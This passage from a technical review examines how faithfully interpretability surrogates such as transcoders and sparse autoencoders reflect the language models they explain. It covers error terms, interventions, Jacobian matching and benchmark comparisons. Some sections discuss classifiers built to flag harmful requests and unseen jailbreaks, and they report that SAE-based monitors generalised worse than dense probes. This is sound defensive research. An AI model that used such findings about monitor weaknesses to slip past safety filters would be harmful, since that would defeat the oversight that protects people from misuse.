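Such errors are comparable only at similar sparsity. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the same recipe to train transcoders for two image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. The SD3.5-medium transcoders left 1–6% of the image activations unexplained, compared with 4–23% for FLUX, but they used 867–2,986 active latents per token, compared with 137–584. The sparsity penalty had the same weight for both models, but it had little effect on SD3.5-medium because the latent activations there were about ten times smaller. Judging by error alone would therefore favor the SD3.5-medium transcoders,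 even though their larger number of active latents makes them much harder to interpret.

A small reconstruction error can make the network's predictions much worse if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, while a large error may not affect them at all. So besides measuring the error, researchers put the reconstruction back into the network and look at the predictions.

### Matching outputs after substitution

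Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting the CLT's reconstruction for every MLP output in the research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, did worse, as did the original neurons with weak activations set to zero.

The choice of prompts affects this figure. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to exclude "boring" tokens, on which agreement would be easy, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%. The filter also excludes the original model's mistakes, so the result does not show whether the replacement model makes the same ones, which somebody investigating a failure would need to know.

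An error of 11.5% is compatible with agreement on only half the prompts because small errors add up over many layers. The research model has 17 MLPs. If each substitution independently left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would do so about half the time, since $0.96^{17}\approx0.50$. Real errors are not independent, and they can compound because the CLT was trained on the original network's activations but, in the replacement model, receives activations that earlier substitutions have altered.

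*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats an explanation as a sequence of components and proposes axioms that a valid one should satisfy to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. One axiom limits the error that each component introduces. Another limits the accumulated error, because the errors of individual components can compound in the worst case. Another concerns whether the explanation can replace the first part of the network. The paper calls its axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A popular alternative scores an explanation by how well it predicts the output when the tester swaps internal values between inputs. The paper criticises this score because it does not directly compare the internal representations.

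Output agreement can be much higher on a narrower set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's own task prompts. The study found no "extractive" circuits in this language model. The high agreement makes it unlikely that the transcoders lost information needed for the answer, but it does not rule out poor transcoders as the reason no such circuits were found, as the paper concludes it does. The transcoders could have kept the answer and still represented the computation in a form that hid the circuit.

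### Error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original. They run the original network on the prompt, record what the CLT gets wrong at each layer, and add it back as a constant:

$$\hat y^{\ell}+\varepsilon^{\ell}=y^{\ell},\qquad \varepsilon^{\ell}=y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}.$$

They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, and the denominators the network uses to normalise its activations. With those fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the error terms and the prompt's tokens, and the latent fires only if that sum exceeds its threshold. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph showing how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output.

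The exact match checks the code (code verification), but it is no evidence that the CLT is faithful. Any transcoder would pass if the error terms were computed and added correctly. For example, if a broken transcoder always outputs zero, then $\varepsilon^{\ell}=y^{\ell}$, so the error terms supply all of $y^{\ell}$ and the output still matches exactly. A mismatch would reveal a bug, such as an error term added at the wrong layer.

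The size of the error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from latents rather than from errors. Their completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly explained. Their replacement score is stricter and rewards explanations that are complete from the prompt to the output. On one prompt from a patent document, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders scored 0.80 and 0.78 for completeness, but 0.61 and 0.37 for replacement. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led Haiku to refuse. A high score means that the latents account for most of the computation in the graph, but the original network may still compute the answer differently.

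### New kinds of input

A surrogate that agrees with the original network on familiar inputs may not agree with it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, before transcoders became common. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([])[]", with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that control attention in the second layer, either by keeping only a few dimensions or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

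With just four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from training. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only on the new patterns.

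Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that erred in the opposite direction, forcing the second layer to put all its attention on one token. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. A researcher who trusted it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

They found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Agreement was higher on Java, the training language, than on languages the models had not seen. The worst case was an attention head that appeared to copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so a new kind of input does not always lower agreement. The models were still small,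 and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. For transcoders too, an agreement rate applies only to the inputs used to measure it.

A surrogate's score depends on what it is compared with. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions, but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, and the network 87%. It is not very surprising that the direct fit did better than the surrogate, because least squares picks the most accurate linear model on its training data. Still, the gap between 92% and 67% shows that a surrogate's agreement with the network can be a misleading measure of how well it predicts real outcomes.

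Eshbaugh also fitted a network and its linear surrogate to house prices in middle-income areas, then tested them elsewhere. In the richest areas, the surrogate agreed with the network about as well as before (around 0.65), but the network's predictions had got worse, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network did. In the poorest areas, agreement fell to 0.29.

### Matching responses to interventions

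If a surrogate correctly describes the causes of a prediction, changing one of those causes should have the effect that the surrogate predicts. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The attribution graph shows separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas the same reasoning would give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

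They also ran broader tests on the research model. In one, they switched off each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how later latents changed. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the most important interactions, but a rank correlation does not show that the predicted effect sizes are right.

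The most demanding test made the same change to the original network and the local replacement model, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even perfect rescaling of the replacement model's effect would leave an error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The effect at that layer was therefore roughly the right size, and most of the error came from its direction.

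Agreement became much worse over several layers. The direction drifted gradually, but the error in size could become what Ameisen and colleagues call "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original network, the normalisation denominator grows when a perturbation makes the activations larger, which limits the effect, but in the local replacement model it stays fixed. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better, but their predictions about interventions were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly worse in size.

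Some confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. The direct effect of A on B depends on the fixed weights that determine what A writes and what B reads. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost always reduce B, and at one particular choice of layer it is certain to. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the experiment therefore tests only the indirect effects on C and the word.

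The tester also chooses which latents to change, by how much, and at which layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related latents at once, tried a range of layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output at all. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but they make the test easier to pass than one that requires predicting one latent's exact effect at a layer fixed in advance.

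The test also doesn't check anything that is frozen in both models. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should continue with "Sally". The interesting step is how attention finds the earlier "Sally", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally" again. Interventions with frozen attention could confirm that link without revealing how attention found the earlier name.

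The measured effect of an intervention can depend more on the surrogate than on the network. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examined a claim about how language models plan poetry, using several publicly available CLTs. Under the same procedure, the best interventions raised the probability of the intended result by factors that differed by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ranking of these factors followed the CLT rather than the language model. Ratios can also exaggerate weak effects. In one case, the probability rose 33,860-fold but reached only 0.009, so it must have started near 0.0000003. The paper recommends reporting the absolute probability, the baseline and a visible change in behaviour.

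### A transcoder that gets the right answer the wrong way

Two different computations can give the same result, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. A transcoder models a computation, so one can ask whether it is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it uses the same mechanism as the original network.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example where the true mechanism is known. The original network takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which needs two neurons per coordinate:

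$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose coordinates were each either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and they learned the correct latents. He then repeated one input $p$, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, in the training data. At a repetition rate of only 5%, the transcoder learned a latent that detected $p$ and output $p$. The original network has no counterpart to this latent, since it treats $p$ like any other input.

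A version with just three coordinates shows what goes wrong. Let $p=(1,1,1)$, and suppose that near $p$ the only active latent is one that outputs

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2).$$

At $p$ the ReLU returns 1, so the output is $(1,1,1)$, which is correct. At $(1,1,0.5)$ it returns 0.5, so the output is $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ instead of $(1,1,0.5)$. Changing the third coordinate of the input has wrongly changed the first two coordinates of the output.

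The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such a latent. At $p$, the correct solution needs three active latents, one for each coordinate, while the memorised solution needs only one. If $p$ is common enough, the reduction in the penalty is worth an extra latent in the dictionary. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty. In the trained transcoder, the latents for the three individual coordinates had also rotated so that they did not fire on $p$.

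The tester could reveal the fault by comparing outputs on inputs near $p$, but not on $p$ itself. In a language model, $p$ could be a licence text or a famous quotation that appears many times in the training data, but the model itself may well have memorised such a text, in which case a latent for it would be faithful.

Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. He also suggests that the problem is limited because a transcoder replaces one layer at a time and must match the network's state after each. Similarly, a sorting algorithm that had to match another's memory after every step would have little room to differ. The absolute-value example shows that some room to differ remains even within one step.

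### Jacobian matching

The faulty latent shows up clearly in the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. At $p$, the original network and the surrogate have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{true}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
J_{\text{sur}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The six off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6, although the outputs at $p$ are identical. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this squared difference to the training loss. The full matrices would be very expensive to compute for a large network, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

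$$\lVert J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{sur}}\rVert_F^2=K\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\lVert J_{\text{true}}v-J_{\text{sur}}v\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on how $v$ is drawn. In the small example, if $v$ is one of the three coordinate directions chosen at random, then $K=3$. For $v=(1,0,0)$ the products are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, with a squared difference of 2. The other two directions also give 2, so the estimate is $3\times2=6$, as it should be.

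In Olah's toy model, the extra term removed the memorised latent, though the latents for the three coordinates still pointed slightly the wrong way.

Training can satisfy the term without fixing the mechanism. A latent with activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x_1=1$, but its slope there is 1. It barely changes the output and adds almost nothing to an L1 penalty, yet it changes the Jacobian as much as a fully active latent would. Training could therefore add such latents to correct the slopes at the training points and leave the memorised latent in place. Olah reports that a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent helps, because it penalises active latents more equally.

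A perfect match between the surrogate's Jacobian and the network's may not be desirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature makes the derivatives for the others nonzero too. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition. A readable surrogate should leave out the small ones, but nobody knows in advance how much of a mismatch comes from superposition and how much is error.

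### Jacobians of real transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a Jacobian test on real language models, though it tested existing transcoders and did not train new ones with Olah's extra term. It compared the MLP's Jacobian with the transcoder's by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine between them. For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3.

The paper then separated out the transcoder latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, which it calls neuron features. These latents alone reached about the same 0.3, while the rest together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the MLP's most active neurons, with no further training, matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

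This is evidence that most of the other latents do not describe the MLP's local computation, but part of the result follows from the definitions. Each neuron's contribution to the Jacobian is the product of the direction it reads and the direction it writes, so a latent that copies both will contribute something similar, as will the neurons themselves. The figure of 0.05 for the other latents is more informative, because they could have matched the Jacobian by combining several neurons, and apparently most did not.

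Two other findings support this. In one type of transcoder, the latents that matched no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, so training had changed many of them little, whereas latents that matched a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to theirs. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of a population of less closely aligned latents had no strong effect.

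The paper acknowledges that it tested only slopes, not larger interventions, and only on one type of transcoder, which uses JumpReLU. A latent could also describe a real pattern that the MLP computes across many neurons, and a reader might find that description more useful than the neurons themselves. Olah's point about superposition also applies, since nobody knows what cosine a perfectly faithful sparse surrogate would reach. The limit is presumably below 1, but 0.3 seems unlikely to be close to it when a plain selection of neurons does at least as well.

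### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A cross-layer transcoder can also be unfaithful because a latent in an early layer can write directly to much later layers. Some interpretability researchers argue that its training loss favours solutions that skip intermediate steps.

Suppose a network has two MLP layers, where the first reads $x$ and writes $B=\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the second reads $B$ and writes $C=\text{ReLU}(B)$. A faithful surrogate needs two active latents, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can instead use a single latent in the first layer that reads $x$ and writes both $B$ and $C$. Its output is correct for every possible $x$, so testing it on new inputs cannot reveal that it skips the second step. A tester can reveal this by setting $B$ to zero between the layers, because $C$ then becomes zero in the original network, while the surrogate still writes it.

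The shortcut also receives a smaller penalty. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each latent by $\tanh(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a)$, where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant and $W$ is the concatenation of the latent's decoder vectors for all layers. If both decoder vectors have length 1 and $c=a=1$, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt2$. The penalty is then $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$ for the shortcut's single latent and $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$ for the two faithful latents. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the total loss is lower for the shortcut, even though its mechanism is wrong.

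Summing the lengths of the decoder vectors, as some have suggested, would raise the penalty on the shortcut only to $\tanh(2)\approx0.96$. To remove the shortcut's advantage in this example, the hyperbolic tangent would have to be applied to each layer separately, so that the penalty on the shortcut was also 1.52.

There are several replies to this argument:

- Often there is no real intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues introduced CLTs partly because networks repeat and amplify the same feature over many layers, and one latent is then a fair summary. Whether it is fair in a given case is testable, by blocking the information that passes between the layers and checking whether the later result survives.
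- Skipping steps gets expensive when the computation is complicated. A single layer may need a separate latent for every combination of inputs, where two layers could reuse a few intermediate results. This limits the problem without removing it, because common combinations may still be worth memorising.
- Somebody who only wants to predict outputs may not care about the route. That is a fair reply for that use, but people often trace circuits precisely to learn whether a model works something out in steps or looks it up.
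- Two kinds of transcoder may disagree about a real model because the per-layer version has invented a step. Without knowing the true mechanism, disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, giving the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as an example. Per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark exciting each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this interaction. They write that the CLT is unfaithful here if the interaction also happens in the original model. But CLTs and per-layer transcoders had broadly similar faithfulness in their perturbation tests, which suggests that skipped steps were not the main source of error.

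*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from CLTs for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but the evidence for that is weak. An MLP neuron writes only to its own layer, so a latent that correctly summarised a feature built up over several layers would also resemble no single neuron.

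### Open models standing in for closed ones

Many researchers cannot inspect the internals of the model they care about because its developer offers it only as an online service, so they study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. The surrogate is then a whole language model that was not trained to imitate the original. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this practice with a hierarchy of comparisons much like the one for transcoders.

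They used eleven models, including open ones from the Llama and Qwen families and closed ones such as GPT-4o. One task was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question. For each question they computed the log-odds,

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}),$$

which many online services reveal. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, $\Delta\ell$, as that sentence's attribution. For open models they could also compare the internal response to the removal. They scored agreement between two models by $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains.

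| Level | What they compared | Median $r^2$ on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | Average attention to each part of the text | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal response to a removal | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Alignment of that response with the answer | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention with another's attributions | 0.002 |

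Agreement between the models was higher on answers than on which sentences mattered. Agreement on attributions fell to 0.168 when single words were removed instead of sentences. The attention result is the most useful warning because the models attended to nearly the same text, but attention barely indicated which text affected the answer. Similar internals are therefore poor evidence of similar reasons if the similar part does not affect the output.

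The gap between predictions and attributions is partly an artefact of pooling questions whose answer is yes with those whose answer is no. Two models that usually answer correctly will both give high log-odds for the first group and low log-odds for the second, which produces a high $r^2$ even if their log-odds are unrelated within each group. The median $r^2$ was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions among yes questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 among no questions. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models got right, attribution agreement was clearly higher than prediction agreement. However, keeping only those questions also narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower $r^2$, so the result does not show that models agree better on reasons than on answers.

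Results varied widely between prompts, which the averages do not show. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it did so 47% of the time. Choosing prompts by the open model's confidence did not improve the results.

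Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers and did not test SAE latents. They warn that removing sentences may not be the right test for claims about circuits. A researcher who trains a transcoder on an open model to explain a closed one needs to validate the transcoder against the open model and the open model against the closed one. The transcoder can match the open model very well even if the open model fails to match the closed one, and nobody outside the company that owns the closed model can check its circuit directly.

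## Testing the surrogate on its intended use

Agreement between a surrogate and the original network justifies relying on the surrogate for some purposes but not others. Medical device developers state a computational model's purpose before they collect evidence, following ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

### From a decision to the evidence

A V&V 40 assessment begins with a question of interest, the decision somebody has to make. The context of use then states what the model will contribute to that decision, over what range of cases, and alongside what other evidence. Assessors rate the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. They combine the two ratings into a level of risk, and a riskier use needs stronger evidence.

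In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) assessed risk this way for simulated patients used to test software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support. They rated the simulation's influence as medium because bench tests and clinical data would also inform the decision. They rated the consequence of a wrong conclusion as low because other safeguards would prevent it from harming a patient. The overall risk was therefore medium-low.

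They accepted a prediction if it fell within a 90% confidence interval or had an average error of at most 10%. Where neither criterion applied, they accepted a reasoned justification instead, which makes the test much easier to pass. For four real patients, they fitted the model to one stretch of recording and predicted a later stretch without further fitting. The predictions explained 81–98% of the variation in lung volume. They considered four patients enough for this level of risk, but not for decisions with greater consequences.

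Hennigs and colleagues had not finished verifying their code, so they said their validation results depended on the code being correct. Without verification, a mismatch with patient data could come from the model or from a bug.

### A statement of use for an SAE

Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests to its chatbot, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) unlike any in the training data. An illustrative statement of use might look like this:

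| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which requests should go to a human reviewer? |
| Context of use | A classifier reads a few SAE latents at one layer of one chatbot, on requests that include new kinds of jailbreak |
| Influence | Medium if other filters also run, high if an unflagged request gets no further check |
| Consequence | High, because a missed request could help somebody cause serious harm |
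| Quantity of interest | The share of harmful requests caught for each new kind of jailbreak, at a fixed rate of false alarms |

The false alarm rate matters because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Explained variance isn't in the statement because a surrogate can reproduce activations well and still lose the information this classifier needs.

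The company would also compare the SAE with simpler methods. That comparison is separate from validation, because a classifier can be good enough for its use and still perform worse than a simpler one. Most studies of SAEs on practical tasks report whether the SAE beat a baseline, not whether it met a standard set in advance.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The closest published study to this example is in a 2025 progress report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They compared SAE classifiers with a dense linear probe, which learns a weight for every coordinate of the activation vector. They had hoped that a classifier limited to a few latents would learn fewer accidental patterns and so classify new kinds of prompt more accurately.

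The training set had 4,046 prompts, made up of harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Others were made harmless by an added instruction, such as to count the words in the text. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, such as to repeat the text in capitals. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it.

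On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts.

The limit of 20 latents does not fully explain this result. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and it too did significantly worse than the dense probe on new prompts. With $w$ as the probe's weights and $\hat h$ as the reconstruction,

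$$w\cdot\hat h=(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot z+w\cdot b_{\text{dec}},$$

so this probe draws on every active latent in $z$. Its poor result suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The dictionary may lack the necessary directions, or the encoder may have chosen poor codes. To separate these, a tester could keep the decoder, search for better codes, and train the probe again on the new reconstructions.

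Part of the failure came from a mismatch between the training data and the context of use. The original SAEs had not been trained on the chatbot's conversations, and further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Smith and colleagues did not determine what caused the rest. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent, or Gemma may have no such single concept, in which case the dense probe was combining many other concepts.

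The SAE latents did help Smith and colleagues find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. They also thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

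This result gives a company choosing a filter a good reason to prefer the dense probe to these SAEs. It is much weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because nobody has checked whether these SAEs were built correctly, and errors in their construction could explain the failure.

### Probing across many datasets

Any single task may not suit SAEs, so a broader test is useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations with classifiers trained on SAE latents, across 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The baselines include logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The paper also tests settings with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where sparse latents might help.

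On average, the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression in every condition. They sometimes won on individual datasets, but with 113 datasets some wins will happen by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared combinations of methods with and without SAEs, because an SAE that was worse on average could still help a combination if its wins were predictable. They found no combination with SAEs that consistently beat one made only of baselines.

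Simple methods also gave similar results to SAEs in finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues note that many earlier successes each involved a single example, with baselines of varying quality, so those results might also disappear against stronger baselines. An SAE that beats a baseline would also need to be compared with a partly random SAE, because Korznikov and colleagues found that such SAEs came close to trained ones on sparse probing.

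The researchers also suspect that reconstruction loss is a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

### AxBench and its supervised dictionaries

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. For detection, a method had to separate synthetic texts containing one of 500 concepts from texts without it. For steering, it had to make a language model include the concept in an otherwise normal answer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs, and the basic SAE method used the latent that each description belonged to.

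For detection, the basic SAE method averaged 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the same SAEs scored 0.917. Much of the initial failure therefore came from the descriptions or the choice of latent. Four baselines still did better, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly. Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering, where prompting worked best, followed by finetuning.

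AxBench also includes supervised dictionaries, which provide a reference standard for SAEs. Each direction in these dictionaries comes from labelled examples of a concept. The simplest method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and ReFT-r1 was competitive on both tasks.

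If a supervised direction works at a layer where every SAE latent fails, the information was available there and the SAE did not isolate it in a usable latent. If the supervised direction fails too, a single direction at that layer may be unsuitable for the task. Supervised dictionaries can therefore help locate a fault, even though comparing them with SAEs is unfair because SAEs learn without labels. But a supervised direction may combine many features that happen to separate the examples, as the dense probe for harmful intent may have done, so it cannot be treated as a known feature of the network.

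### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users label their posts with tags such as "baseball". For each SAE latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.

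They dropped tags with too few posts and latents whose direction seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best pairings. To steer Gemma-2-9B, they fixed the chosen latent at one of 20 strengths on every token. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$), following the instruction ($i$) and including the concept ($c$). As in AxBench, the overall score was the harmonic mean,

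$$\frac{3}{1/f+1/i+1/c},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, the prompt asked how to say "good evening" in French while they steered with an "alcohol" latent. The model gave the right answer and added a warning about drinking. The ratings were 1 for fluency and 2 for the others, so the overall score was $3/(1+0.5+0.5)=1.5$.

On several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. It still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, and the results largely agreed with AxBench's. The latents in their 50 pairings steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so better wording alone doesn't explain the improvement.

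Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some latents steer well. Their results are weaker evidence that SAEs can match finetuning, because they searched for the concepts that their SAEs matched best. AxBench chose the concepts first and then tested how well each method could produce them, which is a much harder test. A user who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find no good latent for it.

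The LoRA score also came from AxBench's concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better with the tags than with AxBench's descriptions, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have done better with them too. Settling this would require training LoRA on the same tags.

The two studies differed in the layers, SAE sparsity, concepts and choice of latents, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also list steering strength as a difference, saying that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept.

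Jørgensen and Hansen took some care against overfitting. They tuned their method only on layer 32 and seven forums, then also tested it on layer 17 and four other forums. In separate tests, less sparse SAEs steered about as well, and the filter for latents that affect the output made only a modest difference. The judge made mistakes, such as giving no credit for the concept when a "spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Such mistakes could have lowered scores in both studies.

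Jørgensen and Hansen's method failed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an independent experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, found that one well-chosen latent steered better than AxBench would suggest, though still worse than a plain instruction. Some Llama latents can therefore steer, so the method may have failed because of the SAEs it used or because its settings had been tuned on Gemma.

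### Dictionary, selection or training?

To find out why an SAE failed at a task, a tester needs to change one thing at a time and keep the concepts and scoring the same. The existing studies cover only parts of this:

| What to change | What an improvement would implicate | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The latent chosen for a concept | Selection or labelling | Detection in AxBench rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve |
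| The SAE's training data | Training | Chat data closed about half the gap for harmful intent |
| An SAE latent for a supervised direction | The dictionary, if no other latent works either | ReFT-r1 was competitive at detection and steering in AxBench |
| How strongly and for how long to steer | The intervention | Gradually weaker steering reduced a common failure |

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) found that steering at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. With this change, steering with one SAE latent beat a difference-in-means direction on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. An SAE can therefore look useless because of how researchers intervene with it.

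The causes appear to differ by task. In AxBench, poor selection explains most of the detection failure but not the steering failure. For harmful intent, training data explains about half the gap, and selection probably doesn't explain the rest, given the result with the reconstructions.

### Discovering concepts or acting on known ones

Perhaps these studies tested SAEs on the wrong uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are weak when the user already knows the concept, as in detection and steering, but strong when the user wants to find new ones. For example, researchers could use SAEs to generate hypotheses about which properties of a headline attract readers.

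Their explanation for the failures is that SAEs have good alternatives when the concept is already known. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so a prompt works well for steering. For detection, an SAE's latents add no information to what is already in the activations. Unlike these alternatives, though, an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts. Errors also matter less in discovery, because a researcher can test each candidate separately and discard the ones that fail.

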